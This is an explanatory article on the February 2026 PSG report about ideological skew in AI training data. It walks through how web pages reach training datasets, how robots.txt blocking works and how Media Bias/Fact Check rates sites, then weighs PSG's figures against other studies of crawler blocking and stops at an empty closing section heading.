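# The 2026 PSG report on ideological skew in AI training data

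## How web pages become training data and how publishers refuse

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to predict and produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Much of the training text comes from the public web, where programs called crawlers automatically visit pages and copy them. In February 2026, PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good published a report arguing that the largest single source of this text leans toward conservative and factually unreliable sites, because center-left and reliable outlets refuse crawlers more often. Judging that claim requires knowing how a page gets into a model and how a publisher can keep it out.

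### From a news site to an archive

Suppose a regional newspaper posts a story about its city's budget. The story can begin its path to a training dataset when a crawler visits the page. The crawler may belong to an AI company or to Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose crawler is called CCBot. Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers the kind of web data that only large search companies had. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, it has about 18 staff and an archive of more than 10 petabytes, which anyone may download for free. It publishes a new crawl roughly once a month, typically with more than two billion pages.

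CCBot cannot visit everything, so Common Crawl ranks websites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* (2026) gives the formula:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v, u)

The sum runs over every other site u, and d(v, u) is the number of links between that site and site v. A site that links directly to the newspaper adds 1 to the newspaper's score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site three links away adds 1/3. Common Crawl regards this score as harder to inflate with networks of fake sites than PageRank, the measure Google built its search engine on.

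For the Mozilla Foundation study *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main engineer about how it selects pages. Each crawl starts from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. Each address gets its site's score, plus extra points if CCBot has not fetched it for some time. Common Crawl then adjusts the cut-off score until the selection fits the maximum size of one crawl. A high score gets a site into the crawl and increases the number of pages CCBot takes from it. A national newspaper that many sites link to therefore has many pages in every crawl, while a regional paper may be included one month and left out the next.

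The crawl is not a representative sample of the web. In *CC as % of the web?* (Thompson and Skrenta, 2025), a discussion on the project's mailing list, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta, described it as "by no means comprehensive". CCBot samples pages from a site rather than copying the whole site. It runs from servers in the United States, so a site with several language versions may send it the English one. It does not log in to sites, so it misses much of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. It also skips sites that refuse it.

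A good link score also doesn't mean good text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, compared how much of each site the foundation's crawler, CCBot, had fetched with how many of the fetched pages a standard quality filter would keep. Across 5.65 million sites, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08). "Quality" here means a classifier's guess at how useful a page is for training, which doesn't directly measure accuracy.

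### From the archive to a dataset

Developers filter the raw archive before training on it, because it is full of menus, error messages, spam and pornography. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every step.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 crawls from Common Crawl, up to December 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Filters for spam, adult sites, length, odd symbols, repetition and language (English only) | 38.8 billion |
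| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages that recur across documents | 9.7 billion |
| Selection for the final mix | 3.15 billion |

The budget story is in English and of ordinary length, so it should pass the first filters. The software then removes duplicates, keeping one copy if CCBot fetched the story several times. If forty papers ran the same wire report under different page headers, the near-copy step keeps only the most recently crawled version.

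A classifier then sorts each remaining page into one of 24 topics, including "Politics", and another gives it a quality score. The quality classifier was trained using instruction data, chatbot conversations and explanations written for a Reddit forum as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. The developers then decide how much to take from each topic and quality tier, and they repeat some of the best-scoring pages. About one in eighty captured documents reached the final mix, though much of what was removed was duplicates, junk and text in other languages.

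No step in this sequence rates a page for political lean or truth. The filters can still strengthen or weaken any slant carried over from the archive if they happen to favor the writing style of one kind of site.

Most of the text in the finished datasets still comes from web crawls. Developers measure datasets in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2020 Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens in the dataset for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl's share is not much lower in today's open datasets. In the Olmo 3 mix, it accounts for 76.1 percent of 5.93 trillion tokens, followed by academic documents (13.6 percent) and computer code (6.9 percent). *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a smaller open model whose mix is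 roughly 80 percent web data. Only part of the crawled text is news. The sites that appear most often in Common Crawl include Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and Fandom.

Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial chatbots can give such a figure for them. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into proprietary, open-weight (which anyone can download and run) and truly open. Only the truly open models come with their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and others also run their own crawlers, so Common Crawl gives some indication of what is in their data, but perhaps not a very clear one.

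### Pretraining and post-training

The finished dataset is used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training software then compares the prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. This happens trillions of times, and the budget story contributes a small share of those adjustments.

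After pretraining, an LLM continues whatever text it receives and follows instructions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In one common method, workers write example answers and rank several of the LLM's replies to the same question, and the developers then train the LLM to produce replies like those that ranked high. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 models at 45 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the pretraining figure. The amount of data is a poor measure of its influence, though. The Olmo 3 developers kept question-and-answer material out of pretraining partly because small amounts of it change test results so much.

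A chatbot can also draw on the budget story without being trained on it. In retrieval, the software fetches web pages when a user asks a question, and the model uses them to write its answer. A publisher may want to allow retrieval but forbid training, or the reverse.

### Refusing a crawler

Publishers mostly refuse through robots.txt, a plain text file that sits at the top level of a website and lists which crawlers may visit which pages. The convention dates from 1994. A short file might look like this:

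```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/

User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 2
Disallow: /drafts/
```

"User-agent" names the crawler that the lines below it apply to. "Disallow: /" covers every page, since every address on a site begins with a slash. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* page recommends the first two lines for blocking CCBot. The file also disallows GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, from every page except those in the press-kit folder. "Allow: /press-kit/" opens that folder because the more specific rule takes precedence. The asterisk stands for all crawlers that the file does not name. "Crawl-delay: 2" is a request that they wait two seconds between pages, and the last line disallows the drafts folder.

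Under the robots.txt standard, crawlers may access a whole site unless the publisher writes rules against it. To refuse AI crawlers, a publisher must either name each one or block all crawlers, including those of search engines. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, about 13 percent of 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had rules for AI crawlers.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Common Crawl states that CCBot obeys the file, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Some publishers therefore also block crawlers at the server. A crawler normally sends its name with each request, and the server can withhold content from crawlers the publisher doesn't want. A study of robots.txt files alone will miss this practice. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) calls it active blocking and measures it separately.

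Publishers will soon have a simpler way to refuse AI training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that on October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honor a single robots.txt entry, "User-agent: __usage_ai-training". The entry names a use instead of a crawler, so one rule covers every participating company. An Anthropic engineer wrote the draft standard, and Anthropic has begun to build support for it. Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year; OpenAI and Anthropic have set no date. OpenAI adds in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing crawler rules will stay in force. All the blocking studies to date cover the older method, in which publishers block each crawler separately.

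### Crawlers for training, for search and for users

AI crawlers do different jobs, and a publisher can treat each one differently.

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Collecting text that may go into training | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic), CCBot (Common Crawl) |
| Indexing pages for AI search | OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI), Claude-SearchBot (Anthropic), PerplexityBot (Perplexity) |
| Fetching a page because a user asked | ChatGPT-User (OpenAI), Claude-User (Anthropic), Perplexity-User (Perplexity) |

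Google-Extended fits none of these rows. It is a name that publishers can write in robots.txt to control the use of their pages in training, and it has no separate crawler, according to Momentic's *AI user agents, bots and crawlers to watch (October 2026 update)* (2026).

OpenAI tells publishers that they can allow OAI-SearchBot, and so appear in ChatGPT's search answers, while blocking GPTBot. It warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that, until December 2025, the company's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the agents that follow robots.txt.

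Studies differ in which crawlers they count. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compiled a list of 63 AI agents that includes CCBot, ClaudeBot, ChatGPT-User and Google-Extended, and one of their main measures is whether a site fully refuses at least one of them. A newspaper that refuses only ChatGPT-User therefore counts as blocking AI, even though it lets every training crawler copy its pages.

### How Media Bias/Fact Check rates a site

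Researchers also need a label for each site so they can compare left-leaning sites with right-leaning ones, or reliable sites with unreliable ones. Most of the blocking studies take their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a private organization that has rated nearly 10,000 active sources. MBFC's *Methodology* page describes two scales.

The first score measures political lean, from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Economic outlook and social values each make up 35 percent of the score, and balance in news stories and slant in opinion pieces each make up 15 percent. MBFC's own example is an outlet that favors a regulated market (−2.5), holds progressive social views (−7.5), reports with a moderate left slant (−5) and runs neutral editorials (0). The weighted total is about −4.3. Scores within two points of zero are labeled Least Biased, scores from 2 up to 5 on either side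 are Left-Center or Right-Center, and anything beyond is Left or Right, so the example is Left-Center.

The factual scale runs from 0 to 10, with 0 the best score. Failed fact checks count for 40 percent, sourcing and transparency for 25 percent each, and one-sidedness for 10 percent. An outlet that scores 1.9 or below is rated High or Very High, and one that scores 6.5 or above is rated Low or Very Low. MBFC also assigns a credibility level based on points for factual reporting, audience size and age, and political moderation. A Least Biased source earns three points for moderation, while a Left or Right source earns one.

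Human reviewers assign the ratings based on at least ten headlines and five full stories per source, and the chief editor makes the final decision. MBFC describes the ratings as structured human assessments that mainly fit American politics, and does not claim they are scientifically conclusive. Each rating covers a whole outlet, so a careful budget story on a site rated Low also counts as Low.

Political lean and reliability are also hard to separate in this database. In July 2026, Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* page listed 1,231 low-credibility sources to the right of zero and 527 to the left. MBFC attributes the imbalance to the sites that users submit and to the growth of right-leaning networks with weak editorial standards. Because of this imbalance, a researcher who finds that unreliable sites allow more crawlers will probably find that right-leaning sites do too, even if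 no publisher's decision is political.

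## What the PSG report measured and found

Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm in Washington, checked 153 American news and political sites with MBFC ratings to see which of 27 AI crawlers each site allows. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good published the results on February 24, 2026, as *AI Large Language Model Training: The Potential Risks of Ideological Skewing*. The method and figures below come from PSG Consulting's press release of the same day, *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), and not from the full report, which may include details that the release omits.

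### The people behind it

Page Gardner founded both organizations that published the report. PSG Consulting advises nonprofits, advocacy groups and campaigns, according to Gardner's biography at the Women's Media Center. Innovating for the Public Good is a nonprofit that looks for new ways to protect democracy. Gardner spent more than 20 years in senior campaign jobs before founding the Voter Participation Center and the Center for Voter Information, which register voters and encourage them to vote. The Center for Voter Information is the nonprofit in the headline of ProPublica's *A Nonprofit With Ties to Democrats Is Sending Out Millions of Ballot Applications* (2020).

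Innovating for the Public Good raises money through ActBlue, a donation platform for Democratic candidates and progressive causes. In its appeal there, the organization sets out a plan to "defeat autocracy" and accuses "The Right" of working for decades to leave Americans with fewer rights and opportunities.

Dewey Square has Democratic roots too. Its chief executive and co-founder was national field director for the 1992 Clinton–Gore campaign and held senior posts at the Democratic National Committee in 2000 and 2004, according to Dewey Square Group's *Michael Whouley*. Tim Chambers, who speaks for the research in the press release, runs the firm's digital arm. According to Dewey Square Group's *Tim Chambers*, that arm includes a practice that counters online disinformation during campaigns, and he was previously a technology executive at Sony.

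People with long careers on one side of American politics commissioned and carried out the study, and its main finding is that the other side's media have an advantage. This doesn't make the count wrong, and anyone with the list of outlets can repeat most of it by downloading 153 robots.txt files. Those political ties are a better reason to examine which outlets the researchers sampled, how they grouped them, and which comparisons PSG chose to publicize.

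### The published figures

Pairing 27 crawlers with 153 outlets gives 27 × 153 = 4,131 combinations. An access rate is the share of a group's combinations in which the outlet lets the crawler in. The release has these figures:

| Group of outlets | Access rate | Explicit blocks | Median share blocked among the seven "highest-impact" crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center-left | below 40% | about 32% | 100% |
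| Conservative | not in the release | about 4% | 0% |
| Far-right | nearly 80% | a little over 3% | 0% |
| "High" factual rating | below 50% | not in the release | not in the release |
| "Very low" factual rating | about 90% | not in the release | not in the release |

PSG gives the conservative and far-right figures for explicit blocks only as ratios. The center-left rate is roughly eight times the conservative rate and nearly ten times the far-right rate, which puts the conservative rate at about 4 percent and the far-right rate at a little over 3 percent.

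A median of 100 percent means that at least half of the center-left outlets block all seven crawlers, and a median of zero means that at least half of the conservative or far-right outlets block none. Medians can exaggerate a small difference. In a group of 25 outlets where 13 block every crawler and 12 block none, the median is 100 percent, but it would drop to zero if one of the 13 stopped blocking crawlers. The access rates show that the gap here is much wider than one outlet, and they are a better guide to its size. The release doesn't list the seven crawlers or explain what makes them high-impact.

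Nor are 4,131 combinations 4,131 separate pieces of evidence. One publisher usually decides about all the crawlers, and a newspaper chain may put the same file on every site it owns. PSG's release has no group sizes, but suppose each group had 30 outlets and, as a worst case, that every outlet either admitted all the crawlers or refused them all. The standard error, a measure of how far a result typically strays by chance, for an access rate of 40 percent would then be

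√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.09

or nine percentage points. For the difference between 40 and 80 percent it would be about twelve points. The gap of 40 points is more than three times that, so chance is a poor explanation for it. A lopsided choice of outlets is a more realistic worry, although it would have to be very lopsided. Adding five outlets that refuse every crawler to a group of 30 would lower a 40 percent access rate only to 34 percent.

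A more serious gap for the political claim is that the center-left is the only group left of center for which the release has figures, although the sample includes left-leaning and nonpartisan sites. If outlets further left are as open to crawlers as far-right ones, the pattern would be that moderate outlets block crawlers more often than partisan ones do, and "skewed toward conservative material" would be a misleading description. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with fewer restrictions at both ends of the spectrum than in the middle.

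The release also presents political lean and factual reliability as two findings, but they may largely be one because lean and reliability overlap in MBFC's database. The release doesn't compare center-left and conservative outlets that share a "High" factual rating, which would be one way to separate the two. If the conservative outlets were still much more open, lean would matter independently of reliability.

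Chambers calls the pattern "a clear inverted funnel", in which exposure to crawlers falls as factual reliability rises. The two published rates fit this description, but they cover only the "very low" and "high" ratings. Confirming a steady decline would also require the rates for the ratings in between.

PSG exaggerates when it describes the research as the first of its kind. By October 2025, the study of blocking by political lean already existed, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues had found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites.

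### What counts as access

According to the release, center-left outlets leave less than 40 percent "of data" accessible to crawlers. The figure measures the share of crawler permissions granted, not the amount of data available. For example, a center-left newspaper with a million pages that admits 10 of the 27 crawlers would have an access rate of 37 percent, yet each of those ten could copy all million pages. A far-right blog with 5,000 pages that admits 21 crawlers would have an access rate of 78 percent, but each crawler could copy at most 5,000 pages.

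It also matters which crawlers the newspaper allows, since the ten might mostly serve AI search rather than training. The release describes all 27 as tools that collect training data but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell from it how many actually do.

The explicit blocks raise another puzzle, because they account for only about half of the closed share. If fewer than 40 percent of center-left combinations are open, more than 60 percent are not, and explicit blocks cover 32 points of that. The same sum works for an average outlet facing 27 crawlers:

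| Crawlers, out of 27 | Average center-left outlet | Average far-right outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | fewer than 11 | between 21 and 22 |
| Explicitly blocked | about 9 | about 1 |
| Neither | more than 7 | about 5 |

On far-right sites, then, most of the closure comes from something other than explicit blocks.

Outlets in the "neither" row may have a blanket rule against every crawler that their robots.txt files don't name, or they may turn crawlers away at the server. Or the researchers may have put partial restrictions in a separate category. Jessica González, co-CEO of the media-reform group Free Press, suggests this last possibility by writing in Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* that sites can block crawlers, partially block them or let them crawl freely. The article links to the full report.

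A crawler that respects the outlet's wishes gets nothing under a blanket rule or a server block, but a partial restriction might close only a drafts folder or a page of search results and leave every article open. If the whole "neither" row consisted of partial restrictions like that, crawlers could read most of the site in about 68 percent of center-left combinations and about 97 percent of far-right ones. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 29, and "less than 40 percent accessible" would badly overstate how closed center-left outlets are. The direction of PSG's finding looks solid because center-left outlets would still be the more closed group. The size of the gap depends on a definition that the release doesn't supply.

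### From permission to public opinion

Gardner and Chambers care about these permissions because of what they might do to democracy. The argument that connects the two has five steps.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Center-left and reliable outlets admit fewer crawlers | Dewey Square's count of 4,131 combinations |
| Supply | Crawlers therefore collect relatively more conservative and unreliable text | No count of pages or words |
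| Dataset | The imbalance survives filtering, weighting and licensing | A tally of licensing deals, but no analysis of a dataset |
| Model | Training on that dataset shifts a model's answers | No test of a model |
| Public | Those answers shift what people believe | No study of users |

Only the first step is a measurement. The others are reasonable concerns, but each could be wrong even if Dewey Square's count is correct.

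Even inferring the supply of training data from sites' crawler permissions is harder than it looks, partly because the phrase "largest single source" is ambiguous. PSG opens its release by claiming that the largest single source of LLM training data is skewed, but doesn't name the source in that sentence. The rest of the text suggests that PSG means the open web, the pages that crawlers can reach and copy. "Largest" is fair on that reading, since text from web crawls makes up about three-quarters of the training mix for Olmo 3. But a figure for the open web averages over 27 crawlers, while what each company collects for training depends on whether sites admit its own crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

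The phrase could also mean Common Crawl, which Baack calls one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI. Only one crawler, CCBot, collects pages for Common Crawl, so only 153 of the 4,131 combinations, one per outlet, would be relevant. PSG's release doesn't give a separate figure for them.

On either reading, the sample covers only part of the source. Dewey Square looked at news and political outlets, but a good deal of the political text on the open web comes from sites that aren't news outlets. A skew among news sites would skew the whole source only to the extent that news makes up a large part of it or the rest doesn't lean the other way.

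"Skewed toward conservative material" could mean that the available text is more conservative than it would be if nobody blocked crawlers, or that it is more conservative than liberal. Access rates are relevant only to the first claim.

Suppose that center-left outlets publish 300 pages for every 100 from far-right outlets, and that the share of pages crawlers collect matches the access rates. Crawlers would then collect 40 percent of 300, or 120 center-left pages, and 80 percent of 100, or 80 far-right pages. Blocking would cut the center-left share from 75 percent to 60 percent, a large shift to the right, but the collection would still have 50 percent more center-left pages than far-right pages. If both sides published equal amounts, the same access rates would give the far right two-thirds of the pages. Every number in the PSG release is therefore consistent with training data that leans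 left. A count of the text itself would settle whether it does.

Developers discard most crawled text before it reaches a training dataset. In Fast Company Middle East, Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism says of the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues that developers filter and weigh what they collect, so a site's openness to crawlers doesn't show how much a model uses it. The same objection applies to PSG's figures.

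Publishers that block crawlers can still supply training data through licensing. PSG counted about a dozen major public licensing agreements, covering more than 50 publications across the political spectrum. It argues that these agreements don't correct the imbalance because conservative outlets can supply text through both licenses and open crawling.

The word "manipulation" in the release's headline adds a separate claim, that somebody could exploit the imbalance on purpose. The release gives no example of anyone doing so. It also calls the risk "growing" but gives no earlier access figures for comparison. The trend it does describe is a decline in transparency. Since 2020, according to PSG, major developers have replaced breakdowns of their training data with general descriptions.

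### The authors' caveats and recommendations

PSG is more careful in the body of its release than in the headline, and the report's title refers to "potential risks". Its main caveat is that fine-tuning and alignment, which happen after pretraining, may partially offset the imbalance. PSG adds that AI companies disclose too little for independent researchers to check whether this happens.

This complaint is fair, but it also weakens PSG's own case. Outsiders who can't see enough of a commercial dataset to confirm that a company corrected a skew also can't confirm that the skew existed. If PSG means the complaint to cover all models, it is too broad, because researchers can look for the imbalance in the published data of open models such as Olmo 3.

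The release lists other ways bias can enter a model. The contractors who rate its answers may share a background, and a small network of investors and executives owns much of the AI and media industries. PSG also warns of AI "Bothsides-ism", its term for the danger that a company trying to be even-handed will build a chatbot that treats anti-vaccine claims as equal to vaccine science.

According to Pressing Issues, the full report identifies more than a dozen types of bias in training data, including the dominance of English, a tilt toward the Western canon and the overrepresentation of well-resourced publishers. The last of these could work against the effect of blocking, because many well-resourced publishers are established news organizations, the kind of outlet that PSG expects to be scarce in training data. Access rates can't show which effect is larger.

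The report ends with recommendations for policymakers, developers, and state and federal regulators. The release doesn't detail them, but comments from Gardner and González indicate their general direction. Gardner calls on Congress and the states to act, saying, "We either regulate these powerful AI tools or we let them regulate us." González says the report's suggestions would increase transparency and give people access to credible information.

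Transparency would help most with the steps that PSG couldn't measure. If a company published how much of its training text came from each site, anyone could match the list against MBFC's ratings and calculate the slant of the news portion directly. Disclosure wouldn't remove the cause that PSG identifies, which is publishers' choice to block AI crawlers. A center-left newspaper could end its own contribution to the imbalance by deleting a few lines from robots.txt, but it has a good reason not to, because it would be giving away articles that AI companies might otherwise pay for.

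### How others retold it

Other writers who reported the findings tended to drop the distinction between permission and training. BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Bias* (2026), an unsigned article based on the press release, opens by stating that AI systems "are being trained on a diet of information that is structurally skewed". It then claims that a model's output will "inevitably" reflect and amplify the bias in its data, although PSG had allowed that post-training might offset some of it. It also describes the dozen or so licensing agreements as "dozens". In a box labelled "Expert Consensus" at the top, it reports that experts warn of a threat to democratic discourse, but it quotes only Gardner and Chambers.

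González had the full report but claimed more than its evidence supports. According to González, the report finds that LLMs "are disproportionately trained on biased, low-fact and right-leaning sources." That is a claim about what datasets contain, but Dewey Square's figures measure which crawlers a site admits. For the claim to be true, crawlers would have to collect text roughly in line with those permissions, and developers would have to keep it in roughly the same proportions. Both may happen, but the figures González then lists, which are the same access rates and medians as in the press release, don't establish either.

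González also applies the findings to a personal experience. While González was trying to understand a friend's cancer diagnosis, Google's Gemini produced conflicting statements, and the top answers came from unfamiliar junk websites instead of leading cancer research institutes. González writes that the PSG report "helps explain why". It could do so only indirectly, because its sample consists of news and political outlets and contains no evidence about which hospitals and research institutes block crawlers. Also, if Gemini was showing sources, it was probably using retrieval, so a cancer institute could be well represented in the training data and still not appear among the links.

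## The case that crawler blocking tilts the open web to the right

Several research groups with no connection to PSG have found a similar pattern, in which reliable mainstream outlets block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable or right-wing ones do. Their evidence goes back to August 2023, when OpenAI announced GPTBot and told publishers how to block it.

Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute tracked the robots.txt files of the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48 percent of the sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24 percent blocked Google's AI crawler. The rate for OpenAI ranged from 20 percent in Mexico and Poland to 79 percent in the United States. The national samples are small, and the American figure represents 11 of the 14 sites for which Fletcher had December data. Fletcher didn't sort outlets by politics, but in January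 2024 Wired published a survey of 44 American news sites and reported that right-wing outlets were admitting crawlers that most of the others blocked.

Blocking has spread since then. BuzzStream, a digital PR company, checked almost 100 leading British and American news sites and found that 79 percent block at least one training crawler and 71 percent block crawlers that fetch pages for live answers (Tobitt 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*).

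### Reliable sites and misinformation sites

In the most detailed study of reliability, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used MBFC's labels to build two groups totaling 4,079 sites. The 3,369 "reputable" sites have a High or Very High factual rating, high credibility and a lean no stronger than Left-Center or Right-Center. The 710 "misinformation" sites have a Low or Very Low factual rating and low credibility, and MBFC classes them as questionable or as conspiracy and pseudoscience. The study therefore doesn't compare left with right, and it leaves out factually reliable outlets with a strong lean.

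| | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at least one of 63 AI agents | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Refuse GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Refuse CCBot | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Refuse ClaudeBot | 42.2% | 3.0% |
| AI agents named per site, on average | 15.5 | 0.77 |

The figures for individual crawlers come from the Internet Archive's May 2025 copies of the files. The row for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, matters most for training data and supplies figures missing from PSG's release.

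These percentages cover only sites with a robots.txt file, which misinformation sites more often lack. Among all working sites, the figures are about 58 percent and 7 percent.

The archived files also show the trend over time, which PSG's release does not. The share of reputable sites refusing at least one AI agent rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in January 2024 and nearly 60 percent by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. Almost three-quarters of the rise among reputable sites came in the first four months, so the gap was already wide two years before PSG called the risk "growing".

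The test of server-level blocking is less favorable to the argument. The researchers requested each site's homepage under a neutral name of their own, then changed only the name, to ClaudeBot and to Anthropic-AI, another crawler name associated with Anthropic. They repeated the first request at the end to exclude sites whose behavior had changed for unrelated reasons. They counted a site as actively blocking if it answered the neutral name but refused an AI name. 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot, while 18.0 and 10.2 percent, respectively, blocked Anthropic-AI.

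So misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. Of the 56 that turned away both crawler names, only one also refused both in robots.txt, while nearly half of the comparable reputable sites did. If that overlap holds for ClaudeBot alone, a rough estimate combining both methods is that a little over half of reputable sites block ClaudeBot, compared with a little over a quarter of misinformation sites. The gap is still large, but the ratio is about two to one, rather than the fourteen to one found in robots.txt files alone. Studies based only on those files, as most are, will exaggerate the gap.

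Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also checked whether popularity could explain their result, since big sites have more staff to manage crawlers. They compared the popularity ranks of the blocking sites in each group and found similar patterns down to about rank 10,000, after which the groups diverged. They conclude that popularity alone doesn't explain the result. This control is weak because it doesn't compare blocking rates among equally popular sites. They also examined by hand the 14 working misinformation sites among the 10,000 most popular websites. Four of them, or 29 percent, limited AI crawlers, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general. Popularity probably explains part of the result, though 14 sites are too few to settle much.

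### Left, right and center

For political lean, the closest match to PSG's count comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. They collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets with MBFC ratings and looked at who refuses GPTBot:

| Outlets, by MBFC lean | Refuse GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
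| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Left-leaning outlets block GPTBot almost five times as often as right-leaning ones, which supports PSG's argument. But the widest gap is between neutral outlets, which block it most often, and the rest. This pattern of blocking removes the largest share of neutral outlets, a smaller share of left-leaning ones, and hardly any right-leaning ones.

### What AI search can still reach

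Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, followed 8,082 news and media sites with MBFC ratings from January 2022 to December 2025. They combined archived robots.txt files with estimates of how many visitors each site received from search engines and from five AI services. By the end of the period, 2,613 sites had blocked ChatGPT at some point and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, an AI search service, compared with 484 for Claude and 271 for xAI's Grok.

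| Type of site | Share of all sites | Share of blocking sites, depending on the AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 26% | 47–96% |
| Least Biased or Left-Center | 52% | 75–92% |
| High or Very High factual rating | 55% | 85–97% |
| Smallest fifth by search traffic | 20% | 0–8% |

To see what these departures do to the remaining supply, the study calculates a slant index for each AI service every month. In words, it is the average MBFC lean of the outlets that still admit the service, with each outlet weighted by its search traffic in 2022. In symbols:

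Slant(p, t) = Σ s(d) × a(d) / A(p, t)

The sum runs over the pool of outlets d that have not blocked service p by month t. Each outlet's MBFC lean score is s(d), its 2022 search traffic is a(d), and A(p, t) is the pool's total 2022 search traffic. Because the traffic figures stay fixed, the index changes only when outlets enter or leave the pool.

Suppose a pool has three outlets. A center-left paper (−3) has 50 visits, a neutral paper (0) has 30, and a right-wing site (+6) has 20. The index is (−150 + 0 + 120) / 100 = −0.3. If the center-left paper blocks the service, the index rises to +2.4, although no outlet has changed what it publishes. If the neutral paper leaves instead, the index moves slightly left, to −0.43. A departure moves the average to the right only when the departing outlet is to the left of it.

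That property helps show whether blocking removes left-leaning outlets or only centrist ones, which PSG's figures leave open. Zhou and colleagues found that the pools of outlets open to ChatGPT and Perplexity drifted rightward, ChatGPT's the most. Both pools began slightly left of zero, so losing only neutral outlets would have moved them further left. When weighted by traffic, the outlets that dropped out must therefore have been to the left of the pool as a whole. This is the best evidence that blocking tilts the supply of news to the right rather than only removing centrist outlets.

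The drift is small, however. The study doesn't tabulate the values, but the chart that plots them runs only from −0.5 to +0.2. MBFC's Least Biased band is four points wide, so the traffic-weighted average in each pool remains close to neutral.

A bigger limitation is that the study leaves out training crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot. It counts an outlet as blocking ChatGPT only if the outlet blocks OAI-SearchBot or ChatGPT-User, so a newspaper that blocks GPTBot but allows those two stays in the pool. The drift therefore concerns retrieval, while PSG's claim is about training.

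Google's Gemini is the partial exception, because the study counts Google-Extended, which governs both training and the use of pages in Gemini's answers. Nearly all of Gemini's 2,871 blocks come from that one entry. Gemini's figures therefore bear more directly on training than those of the other four services, but the slant of its pool stayed roughly flat, which is a problem for anyone citing the study in support of PSG.

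A worse pool also doesn't necessarily mean worse sources for the user. The study measured where AI services sent visitors in 2025. On MBFC's factual scale, where 0 is best, the average visit from an AI service went to a site scoring between 1.68 (Perplexity) and 2.18 (Grok), compared with 2.50 for ordinary search. The average lean was −0.43 for search, and four of the five services were within 0.05 of that. Claude was further left, at −0.72. Perplexity's referrals drifted right over time, but toward the level of ordinary search.

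Zhou and colleagues used Perplexity, because it had the longest record, to trace what happens after an outlet blocks. The outlet loses 46 to 48 percent of its visitors from Perplexity, and much of that traffic goes to outlets of similar size and, to a lesser extent, similar reliability. When the share of an outlet's peers that block rises by ten percentage points, the outlet's own visits from Perplexity rise by about 52 percent if the peers match it in size, 17 percent if they match it in factual rating and only 4 percent if they match it in lean. Perplexity therefore partly replaces a lost reliable outlet with other reliable ones, but it does little to replace a left-leaning outlet with other left-leaning ones.

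Zhou and colleagues cite a less reassuring audit of AI search, a 2026 study in which Aral, Li and Zuo found that Google's AI Overviews show more low-credibility sources, and more right- and center-leaning ones, than traditional search does.

### Newspapers, size and money

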